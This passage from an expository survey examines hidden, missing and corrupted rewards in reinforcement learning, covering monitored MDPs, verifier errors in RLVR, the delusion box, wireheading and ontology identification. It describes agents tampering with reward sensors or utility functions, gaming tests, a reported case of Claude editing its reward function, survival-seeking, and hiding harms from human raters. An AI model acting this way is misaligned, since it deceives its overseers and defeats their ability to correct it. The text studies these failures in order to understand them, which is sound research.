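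An unseen reward differs from a rare one. A chess program that receives 1 for winning and 0 for every earlier move has rare rewards, but the zeros are accurate. The symbol ⊥ carries no information about the true reward, and an agent that treats it as zero can badly misjudge its actions. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, an agent moves among three places, A, B and C. Going from B to A gives a reward of −10 and coming back gives 2, while a round trip between B and C totals 0. The agent sees its reward only if it asks to be monitored, and asking carries no penalty. If it treats ⊥ as zero, it learns to ask on the way back from A but not on the way there. It then estimates that each round trip to A yields 2, when the true total is −8.

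The same thing happened in experiments on a three-by-three grid, where the goal gave a reward of 1, penalty squares gave −10, and each monitored step deducted 0.2. An agent that treated blank rewards as zeros walked across the penalty squares unmonitored. Another agent discarded every step with a blank reward and learned to navigate only while monitored. The agent that succeeded in every version kept a running average of the rewards it had seen for each square and move, and used that average whenever the reward was blank.

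Parisi and colleagues prove that this last method converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent must be able to reach every combination of environment and monitor states, each reward must be visible in at least some circumstances, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or a blank. Learning is still slower than when every reward is visible. When the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

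The agent's way of exploring must also lead it to check the reward. Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, assuming that an untried action is excellent until they see a reward that shows otherwise. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent never presses the button because it knows about this penalty, and it keeps taking the nearer coin because it never sees a reward that would correct its high estimate. Adding informative rewards everywhere else in the corridor doesn't help. The button is like the destructive test in the inspector's hard game, since the agent has to take an action that is never the best one to find out which action is best.

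### Rewards that never become visible

Some rewards may stay hidden however much the agent explores. For example, a sensor may not cover the garden, or supervisors may never work evenings. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) consider all the worlds that match everything the agent could ever see and differ only in the hidden rewards. The agent can never learn which of these worlds it is in. The paper defines the *minimax-optimal* policy as the best policy for the worst of these worlds, where every permanently hidden reward has the lowest possible value.

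Suppose going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The agent can never see where left leads. A minimax-optimal agent takes the gold, even if going left would have led to the treasure.

Pessimism of this kind can also keep an agent from discovering rewards that are observable but hard to reach. Kazemipour and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that alternates between two goals, one of which is to observe every observable reward. They prove that the amount of experience the algorithm needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

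Minimax-optimal behaviour is safe only relative to the lowest possible reward that somebody has specified, and it can rule out most of what the designers wanted. A robot whose work in the garden is never visible will assume that work earns the lowest reward, so it will avoid the garden if any other option has a better worst case. If every reward is hidden, all actions have the same worst case, and the robot has no basis for choosing between them.

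An agent can do better if it can assume that similar situations have similar rewards. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) train a simulated plant-watering robot that uses a neural network to predict unseen rewards. The robot learned near-optimal behaviour in some environments where, according to the earlier theory, no agent is guaranteed to. But the network sometimes wrongly applied what it had learned in monitored situations to unmonitored ones. The paper's remedy is to train several reward models and choose a policy that does well under the most pessimistic one. The robot's success is consistent with the theory because it depended on the designers' assumption about the hidden rewards, which was true in those environments.

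### A reward that is false

All of this relies on a truthful monitor. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, drop that assumption. In their model each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

observed reward = C(s, R(s))

In most states, the observed reward and the true reward may be equal. But suppose a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum observed reward of 1, whatever the true reward is. The same model covers software bugs, deceived supervisors and agents that tamper with their own reward signal.

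Everitt and colleagues prove a *no-free-lunch theorem* for this model. If any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. As in the argument about the two factories, every world has a twin. In the twin, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption reverses the change, so the agent observes the same numbers and must behave the same way in both worlds. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so it can only do better in one by doing equally worse in the other. The robot might decide that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the cake reading is the false one.

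The theorem allows any corruption, which is extreme, so Everitt and colleagues make the problem much easier. They limit the number of corrupt states, let the agent move freely and assume that most states have fairly high rewards. They can still construct cases where an agent that maximises observed reward loses almost all the possible reward, as does a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, either agent can lose 0.9 per step in the long run, out of a maximum reward of 1.

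The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. It can stand in the shower a thousand times and get the same false reading each time, so averaging the readings doesn't help, although it does help with a verifier's random errors.

Learning becomes possible again if the agent can get information about a state from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. Suppose the robot can ask about the shower from the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom, and knows that a fault distorts its readings in at most one room. At least two of the three answers are correct, so the majority is right. In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by asking about it from more than 2q states, or from one state that the designers have guaranteed to be safe. If this is possible for every state, the careful agent's average regret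 falls to zero over time.

Decoupled feedback might come from watching a supervisor at work, from stories about situations the agent isn't in, or from the occasional detailed inspections that Amodei and colleagues propose. The guarantee requires errors to depend on where the agent is when it asks, not on what it asks about. A short circuit in the shower meets this condition. But a supervisor who sees only part of what happened may misjudge the same kind of mess wherever the robot is when it asks, so the majority can be wrong.

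An agent can reduce its losses without new feedback by choosing at random among states with high observed rewards instead of always going to the highest one. This helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but the agent still doesn't learn which states are corrupt.

### What the RLVR training record leaves out

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a reward corrupted by a verifier that accepts every right answer but also certain wrong ones. With the random errors in the previous section, right answers still earned more on average, but this verifier accepts the same wrong answers every time, so they earn exactly as much as right ones.

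Moya and colleagues ask whether a developer could detect these accepted errors from the complete training record, including every problem, answer, verdict, model weight and gradient. Suppose every accepted answer is right in one world and some are wrong in another, and the same training run takes place in both, with the same verifier and random choices. Neither the model's answers nor the verifier's verdicts depend on which answers are actually right, so both runs produce the same answers, verdicts and weight updates, and their records are identical at every step. Any alarm that the record triggers when there are errors will therefore also go off when there are none.

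Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong is not enough to identify which ones, because the same record would also fit a world in which the right and wrong answers were swapped. An adjustment to training that reduces errors in one of these worlds would reduce right answers in the other, so no adjustment that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing right answers.

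These limits apply to guarantees that would have to hold for every possible assignment of right and wrong, so some monitors may still work in practice. A developer who understands the task can read the answers in the record and notice mistakes, but doing so adds knowledge about correctness that the verifier didn't have.

In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the effect of accepted errors depended on how common they were at the start of training. When they made up 10 per cent of accepted answers, correctness rose. At 30 per cent it rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout. The reward rose in all three runs, so a developer who saw only the reward would have thought that all three were going well.

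To correct the problem, Moya and colleagues add *audits*, which reveal whether particular accepted answers are really right. The model's weights θ then change according to

dθ/dt = g − λ · P · h

Here g is the usual push towards answers that the verifier accepts, h is the direction that makes the audited errors more probable, and λ sets the strength of the correction. P removes any part of h that would change how fast the acceptance rate grows, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must go to right answers. The proof assumes that the audits cover all the accepted errors the model produces and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards those errors. Partial audits can also work if they push the model in much the same direction as full audits would.

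Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, that had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of ordinary training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test problems, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. With audits of every accepted answer, 97.2 per cent were correct, and with audits of a random quarter of them, 95.2 per cent were.

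This is encouraging, but the task was artificial, and the researchers had taught the model to make accepted errors before the experiment. A program could compute the right digits, so the audits were accurate and took no human time. A person auditing a quarter of the answers in Yin and colleagues' maths run would need 256 hours, even at a minute per answer.

### The extra information each result requires

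Each impossibility result in this section relies on two worlds that look the same to the learner but require different behaviour. The learner can't tell them apart by getting more of the same feedback, and the type of information it would need differs between results.

| Setting | What the learner can't tell | What makes learning possible |
|---|---|---|
| Partial monitoring | Which action is better, if no signal depends on it | An action, possibly a costly one, whose signal separates the cases |
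| Mon-MDP | The value of a reward that is always blank | A truthful view of each reward in some circumstances, or a correct assumption about how hidden rewards resemble visible ones |
| Corrupted reward | Whether a high reading is true | Readings from a safe state, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt |
| RLVR with accepted errors | Which accepted answers are right | Correctness labels for enough of the accepted answers |

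Only some of this information has to be available all the time. A robot that has learned the penalty for spilling water can work unmonitored afterwards, and an auditor who checks answers at random can leave most of them unchecked. But whoever supplies the information must be able to see something that the original scorer missed. An auditor who, like the verifier, read only the last two digits would have approved the same wrong answers, however many he checked.

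## Goals defined over what the agent sees

More information helps only if the agent's goal depends on it. A heating system may have enough data to infer that the bedrooms are freezing, but if its goal is a reading of 20°C on the hallway thermometer, it has no reason to warm them and may even have a reason to tamper with the thermometer. The audits and extra readings described in the previous section correct the reward an agent receives, but they don't determine what its goal is about.

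### Four things a goal can depend on

A goal can depend on an agent's actions, its observations, the state of its environment, or its own internal state, such as its memory. Actions pass from the agent to the environment, and observations pass from the environment to the agent.

| The goal is about | Example for a heating system | What the agent can gain by doing |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The boiler is running | Running the boiler through a heatwave |
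| Observations | The thermometer reads 20°C | Holding a candle under the thermometer |
| Environment states | The house is at 20°C | Heating the house, as far as it can tell what the temperature is |
| Internal states | The system's memory records 20°C | Overwriting the memory |

A goal can also combine several of these. Most people want their house to be warm and also want to feel warm.

An agent whose goal is about its observations will usually leave its memory alone, because changing the record of a reading doesn't change the reading. An agent whose goal is about its memory can either change the memory directly or falsify the reading, since a false reading also ends up in memory.

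Behaviour often doesn't show which type of goal an agent has. If a heating system hasn't learned that it can warm the thermometer directly, it will heat the house whether its goal is about the thermometer's reading or the house's temperature. Even a person who refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality might care only about her experiences, and refuse because she strongly dislikes the experience of going in. That explanation is more complicated than saying that she cares about the real world, but it predicts the same refusal.

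### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which agents would choose to control their own observations. It compares four variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do if it were not limited by its intelligence.

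Ring and Orseau place a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a program, d, for the box. The world produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

The box initially passes on every observation unchanged, but the agent can program it to show anything. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be nearly certain that the box exists.

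The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation. It programs the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent believes that the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The first number is larger when

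P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but doesn't prevent it unless that reward is the maximum.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets its utility once, when its observations indicate that it has achieved a goal, and the utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose achieving the goal takes five steps, while faking the observations takes one but requires a box that may not exist. The agent will choose to fake them if it thinks the probability that the box exists is greater than 1/16.

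The *prediction-seeking agent* gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to produce an easily predictable sequence, which blocks out the complicated real world.

Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* avoids using the box constantly. Its utility depends on how many possible environments it can rule out, and it learns nothing new about the outside world by watching the output of its own program.

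The knowledge-seeking agent shows that a goal computed from observations doesn't always lead to self-deception. Its utility also comes from its history of actions and observations, but it can't supply the observations it needs by writing them itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. That recommendation is doubtful if the agent's job is to keep a house warm, since it might let the pipes freeze to learn which ones burst.

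The other three agents also differ in how much of the world they still see. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to replace their observations. This difference matters in the second half of the paper, where the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case where the only possible change turns the reinforcement-learning agent into a program that sets every reward to zero. As long as its code stays intact, the agent can give itself the maximum reward, so the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because watching for threats exposes it to observations it may fail to predict.

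Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have rigorous proofs. They are most convincing for agents that, like AIXI, explicitly calculate which action will produce the most utility.

### Judging a plan by the present utility function

*Wireheading* usually means taking control of one's own reward signal. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard treats the delusion box as a natural extension of this idea to agents without a reward signal, and argues that agents can avoid it if their utility depends on their model of the world.

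*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains wireheading with the example of a button that AIXI's programmers press when AIXI does something they like. AIXI can get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want. The programmers could put the button in a box inside the agent, and even have the box punish attempts to tamper with it. But if the agent's goal is a high output from the box, it still has a reason to take control of the box.

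Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, proposed a different design, the *observation-utility maximiser*. While a reinforcement-learning agent predicts the reward it will receive after each plan, Dewey's agent predicts what it will do and observe under each plan, then evaluates that prediction with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite the utility function therefore has to score well under the current one.

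Suppose a heating system's utility function gives higher scores to steadier thermometer readings around 20°C. The scores in this invented example show the difference.

| Plan | Predicted future output of the function | Score from the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the house normally | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewrite the function to return 1, then turn off the boiler | 1 | 0.1 |
| Hold the thermometer at 20°C with a small heater | 1 | 1 |

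A reinforcement-learning agent gets as much reward from the second plan as from the third. An observation-utility maximiser rejects the second because its current utility function gives the resulting cold readings a low score. But it still prefers the third plan to heating the house, since that function depends only on the thermometer reading.

Dewey's utility function can depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations, so it could in principle give a low score to any history in which the agent put a heater next to the thermometer. Like the belief-state reward described earlier, this is difficult in practice because somebody has to write a function that recognises the heater, the candle and every other trick.

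The agent can also be uncertain about its utility function and learn more about it over time. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this creates other problems. If the agent is supposed to learn what people want, its designers need a reliable way for it to identify people. Even then, it might find people easier to satisfy after changing their preferences, for example with a drug that makes them want only more of the drug. The agent's current utility function rules this out only if it correctly specifies that people's original preferences are the ones that count.

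### Blue blocks and blue paint

An agent can get a high reward for the wrong thing without interfering with its sensors or its utility function. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued this in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019). His argument has four premises.

1. The world is only partially observable, so many states produce the same observation.
2. The reward grades each observation separately. Even an ideal judge with unlimited time couldn't tell from one image whether the people dying in it are real or the work of a skilled photo editor. No single rating is right for every state that could have produced the image.
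3. A capable, far-sighted agent looks for the best sequence of observations it can bring about.
4. Which sequences it can bring about depends on the environment, including the tools available.

Examining a reward function alone cannot show whether it will lead to good behaviour, because that also depends on the environment.

A summary in the comments under the essay gives an example. Designers want an agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room, so they reward it for seeing blue. This might work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

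The third premise matters because painting may take longer to pay off. Suppose that gathering the blocks takes 100 steps and then fills a tenth of the camera's view with blue. Painting the walls takes 500 steps and then fills the whole view. If the reward at each step is the fraction of the view that is blue, and the agent earns nothing until it finishes, then over T steps it earns

gathering: 0.1 × (T − 100)  
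painting: T − 500

Gathering earns more reward if the agent plans up to 544 steps ahead, and painting earns more if it plans further. The same reward function can therefore seem to work for a short-sighted agent and fail for a far-sighted one. A tamper-proof camera wouldn't prevent this failure, because the painted walls really are blue.

The 2019 essay claims that there may be no reward function of this kind that leads to the right behaviour, which is a stronger claim than that designers might choose the wrong one. In a reply to a commenter, Turner considers rewards that add up a camera's red, green and blue values with fixed weights. He argues that AIXI would behave disastrously under any such reward except one that is always zero.

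The essay acknowledges limits to its argument. If the agent can observe the full state, there is a reward on single observations that makes the desired behaviour the only optimal one, at least in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, though designers may not find it. The problem is likely to be less severe when observations contain more information. Grading the last few observations together doesn't help much, but grading a long history can, as when people compare recordings of an agent's behaviour. A recording of the whole room would show the agent opening the paint, which a final photograph might not. But two different events can still produce the same recording, so this solution depends on what the camera captures.

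### Reward as a shaper of behaviour

Turner later added a notice to the essay saying that he no longer endorsed it and that "This isn't how reward functions work." He objected to the assumption that a reward function specifies the trained agent's goal. He now compares reward to a learning rate that determines how strongly each piece of training data changes the model.

In the GRPO update rule, reward affects only the direction and size of each change to the model's weights. The rule doesn't require the model to represent the reward, predict it or prefer more of it. Training makes some behaviour more likely, but the resulting system may or may not pursue reward.

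In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, TurnTrout defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which probably concern rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training hasn't reinforced any plans for getting it pressed. The robot might even avoid pressing the button, since doing so could replace its interest in clearing up rubbish with an interest in buttons.

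TurnTrout argues that training that selects for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that mainly pursue it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects. The reward record alone doesn't show which of these the agent has learned to pursue.

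Some theorems guarantee that certain learning algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions such as thorough exploration. TurnTrout notes that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A person doesn't become addicted to a drug on the other side of the world just because taking it would be extremely rewarding.

His argument mainly concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without planning through a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI is a reward maximiser, so Ring and Orseau's conclusion about it still applies. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, a question on an online forum, attributes to the writer gwern the opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about which algorithms future systems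 will use. TurnTrout suggests that the key factor is how much of its computation a system uses to search for good actions while it runs. If a system searches explicitly for actions with the highest predicted reward, it is fair to call reward its goal.

Researchers who model people and animals face a similar difficulty. De Font Reaulx describes two competing demands on their concept of reward. Reward should be simple enough to match an innate learning signal, but also valuable enough that an agent ultimately tries to achieve it. A brief burst of pleasure from sugar might meet only the first demand.

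### Do trained models seek reward?

Language models have weakened one of the 2022 essay's arguments. TurnTrout assumed that an agent early in training wouldn't know about reward, so training couldn't reinforce thoughts about it. But a language model has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, TurnTrout acknowledges that training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts the model already has. He also suggests that models may have learned a stereotype of clever AI systems as reward seekers and could imitate it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to make it a system's main goal.

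Many models game proxies, for example by writing a program that returns the expected test answers without doing the required calculation. TurnTrout calls this *specification gaming* and argues that it isn't evidence of reward-seeking in his sense. Responding to results on OpenAI's reasoning models, he says the models are trying to do things like pass the tests, which is different from trying to increase the reward itself.

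TurnTrout's best evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function. By his count, Claude modified the function in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general drive to tamper, but a model might have reward as its goal and still leave the code alone because its other training discourages tampering or because it doesn't detect the opportunity. The few cases of tampering don't prove reward-seeking either, since the model may have changed the function for another reason.

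A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it seeks reward for its own sake. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training data, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. TurnTrout says researchers don't know how to test reliably for reward-seeking that doesn't involve tampering. His proposed test would require a model to choose reward without completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and to try to influence the reward signal itself. Both behaviours would have to emerge from standard training, without instructions or examples telling the model to maximise reward.

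That is a demanding standard, and a model could fall well short of it and still be dangerous. Applying it also requires separating the task from the reward. A commenter on the forum version of the essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* was unsure how to classify some cases and suspected that the distinction wasn't natural. Another suggested looking at where the system intervenes in the chain of events that leads to its reward. This seems more useful in practice, because researchers can often observe whether a model edited a test file even when they can't tell why.

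### What survives of the 2019 argument

The argument's first two premises don't depend on the trained model's goals. If two attempts produce the same observation, a reward computed only from that observation is the same for both. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to gather the blue blocks. An attempt scores 1 if it ends with enough blue in the picture and 0 otherwise. Two attempts gather the blocks, one paints the wall blue and five fail. Under GRPO, all three attempts that score 1 have an advantage of about +1.29. Training therefore reinforces painting as well as gathering, even if the model has no concept of reward.

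The weaker step is inferring what a trained agent will do from what an optimal agent would do. If there was no paint in the training room, training never reinforced painting. An agent that later finds a brush may keep gathering blocks, even though painting would earn more. But it may instead have learned to make its surroundings blue, since gathering blocks did that too. The training rewards are consistent with either possibility, just as the rewards in TurnTrout's example are consistent with both reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

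TurnTrout suggests keeping the reward button out of the agent's reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do, because an early accidental press would reinforce pressing it again. Designers could keep the paint away for the same reason. But then they wouldn't see during training what the agent does with a brush, so they would need to test it with paint, using a scorer that distinguishes a blue block from a blue wall.

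## Goals defined over hidden states of the world

If designers want an agent to gather blue blocks, and not just fill a camera's view with blue, they can try to make its goal depend on the blocks themselves. But the agent can learn about the blocks only through its observations, which it uses to build a model of the world. In practice, a goal about the world therefore has to refer to something in that model, and the designers have to specify what.

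### Computing utility from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, introduces the idea with the example of his dogs. He can't see them as he writes, but he is confident they are in the kitchen, and he believes they are resting because he can't hear them. He wants them to be happy, and he uses his mental model of the house, not what he currently sees, to judge whether they are. Watching a film doesn't affect this judgement, because he knows films are make-believe and keeps them out of his model of the real world.

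Hibbard proposes that an artificial agent should compute its utility in two steps. First, it infers a model of its environment from its history h of actions and observations. The model is the program q₀ that maximises

P(h | q) · 2^(−|q|)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce those observations in response to those actions, and |q| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the agent prefers short explanations. Second, the agent computes utility from the model's internal states:

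u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the model's hidden variables. Suppose a heating system's model gives an 80 per cent chance that the bedrooms are warm, which is worth 1, and a 20 per cent chance that they are freezing, which is worth 0. Its utility is 0.8. Holding a candle under the thermometer doesn't raise this number, because an accurate model includes the candle's effect on the reading.

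Hibbard tests the design on two tiny worlds, each with a delusion box that lets the agent replace its own observations. In one world, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. If its utility depended on what it saw, it could use the box to display its own predictions and get 1 every time. Because its utility depends on the switch in its model, it does better by observing the actual switch. It can then predict three steps out of four with certainty and guess the fourth correctly half the time, for an average of 0.875. With the box always on, it would have to guess every step and would average 0.5.

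The agent can also discover that the switch is separate from its view of the switch. If the agent uses the box for a step or two and then turns the box off, it usually sees the switch in its old position again. Something other than the observation must have stored that position, so the agent's model needs a variable for it.

In Hibbard's other world, the agent never observes the variable that matters and has to infer it from two observed variables. One of the variables also changes unpredictably in 1 per cent of steps, so old information becomes less reliable and the agent has a reason to keep observing.

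Hibbard gives these two examples but no proof for agents in general. In both, the agent declines the box because it needs the information the box would hide. Hibbard points out that in a fully deterministic world, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would gain nothing from further observations, so its utility function would no longer favour them.

The designers must also write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables directly. They can program in a complete model of a game like chess from the start, but Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible for a world about which they know nothing. The physical world falls between these cases. Designers can supply a *specification*, such as a description or a set of images, that the agent later matches to a structure in its model. In the second toy world,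 the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which works only because the model contains exactly one such variable. Hibbard's more realistic example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model, and Hibbard assumes that it has algorithms for doing so.

### Diamonds and strawberries

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, shows why this is a large assumption. It considers an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal is very concrete, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The *ontology identification problem* is how to locate diamonds in the agent's *ontology*, the set of basic things its model contains, when the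 designers don't know what that ontology will be.

AIXI, the theoretical agent from the previous section, considers every program that could predict its observations. If AIXI has a webcam, the designers know that a program's output is a prediction of the webcam's data, but they don't know what anything inside the program means. One program might contain an accurate simulation of every atom in the room, but in an unfamiliar format, and no general rule exists for reading the number of diamonds out of an arbitrary program.

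The designers could instead restrict the agent to models made of atoms. Each model could be a list of atoms in which the number 6 marks a carbon atom and each atom comes with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function can then count the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. This approach fails when the agent encounters evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. None of its models contains protons or quantum fields, so the best explanation it can find is a universe of simple atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that imaginary computer, and its behavior in the real universe is unpredictable.

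A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and lists no formula for it, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. Rebinding is difficult partly because it can require a value judgement. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts towards its goal. People face a similar question when they learn that chimpanzees have some of the mental abilities they associate with persons. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its definition of a programmer also relied on simple atoms, it would have to rebind that definition before it could identify them.

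Any change in how an agent represents the world could break the link between its utility function and what that function was supposed to measure, even if the change involves no major discovery in physics. A practical agent would think about an aeroplane's wings when studying its flight and about atoms when studying its fuel, and it would change its representations whenever it found more efficient ones.

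Designers might avoid writing a definition by teaching the agent with examples. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a teacher who shows an agent objects through a webcam and labels each one "strawberry" or "not strawberry". The teacher means that a strawberry caused the image. But the agent could instead learn that certain patterns of pixels are strawberries, and it could then achieve its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam.

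The teacher can add photographs and plastic strawberries to the lesson and label them "not strawberry". This rules out the simplest pixel concept, at least when the fakes look different or the agent saw someone set them up. It doesn't rule out the concept "things the teacher takes to be strawberries". As long as the teacher makes no mistakes, that concept fits the labels as well as the correct concept does. The two concepts differ only for fakes that fool the teacher, which the teacher can't label correctly.

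### What people's values are about

In the cases so far, the designers knew what they wanted but struggled to describe it to an agent. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that it is unclear what human values even refer to. Almost everything people care about, including trees, cars and other people, is a latent variable in their own models of the world. For example, people infer that a tree is there from the light that reaches their eyes.

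People care about how things actually are, not about their estimate of how things are. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago has had a happy life, although she will never find out. If an AI system convinced her that he had, it would change her estimate without giving her what she wanted. But she can't be valuing the exact physical state of the world, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Some of the things people value may not even exist. If a person wants the ghosts of his ancestors to be happy, and there are no ghosts, it isn't obvious what would count as giving him what he wants.

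The *pointers problem* is the problem of identifying which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model of it. Wentworth sees a dilemma for any AI system that tries to help that person. If the system uses the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes and makes worse predictions. If it uses its own model, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to the things the person values.

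His opening example is an AI system that learns what people want by asking them to rank possible worlds shown in pictures. In one of these worlds a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but none of the pictures shows it. People would rank this world about as high as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. Suppose, to add some numbers, that people rate a world 0 when they see evidence of mass killing and 10 when they don't, and that the pictures reveal a genocide three times in ten. Worlds with a genocide then get an average rating of 7. The system can raise this to 10 by preventing the killing or by keeping it out of the news, so the ratings don't favor prevention over concealment.

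This case is hard for a different reason from the diamond case. The people ranking the pictures know what a genocide is, and an AI system could have the same concept, but the people lack information. In Wentworth's terms, the system is maximising people's estimate of their utility when it should maximise the utility itself. However, talking about the utility itself assumes that "genocide" in the person's model refers to something real, so a full solution still depends on solving the pointers problem.

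Asking people to rank the system's actions instead of pictures of the results doesn't help much. They would have to predict everything an action would cause, using models that may be wrong. Some actions might not fit into their models at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a medieval farmer's model of the world. Watching how people behave also gives incomplete information about their values, because a person's choices don't show how much she values the happiness of strangers they never affect.

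In a reply to Wentworth, Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, agrees with this description of the problem but doubts that the solution is a general method for translating between models. An AI system that adopts a person's values but substitutes its own beliefs may be dangerous from her point of view. If the system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't trust that belief, she has good reason not to trust its plans, even if it has her values exactly right. If she does trust the system's model, a system that reasoned from her beliefs would trust that model too, so it would lose nothing by starting from her beliefs. In Demski's view, the system should use the beliefs and ways of reasoning that people would endorse on reflection, rather than copy their everyday beliefs with all their errors.

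He illustrates this with depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition but which may really be a group of problems that reinforce one another. An AI system that understood each problem in detail might have no variable for depression. It could still help if people had good reason to think its estimates tracked the truth about depression, just as a patient can trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement over his own. The system's estimates should match the truth. If designers instead rewarded the system for matching people's estimates, it could succeed by misleading people.

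Demski's approach treats the ghosts in a similar way. Someone whose morality centered on a belief in ghosts may not trust his first reaction to losing that belief. He would want to think carefully about what to value now, and a helpful system would assist him with that instead of choosing a translation for him. This is a reasonable account of what people should want from such a system, but it leaves open how to build one and how people could tell that the system's estimates deserve their trust.

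### Rewards that take an experiment to measure

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) avoids the need to match one model to another by changing what a reward can depend on. For example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, might donate money to prevent malaria in Africa. She may never see the result, but the donation makes an observable difference somewhere, and she could check with enough effort.

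Kosoy shows that the obvious approach, attaching a reward to each hidden state of a model, can make learning impossible, as in the hopeless games described earlier. Two states with different rewards may produce the same observations whatever the agent does. Alice would have the same problem if she cared about an invisible monster whose existence made no difference to anything.

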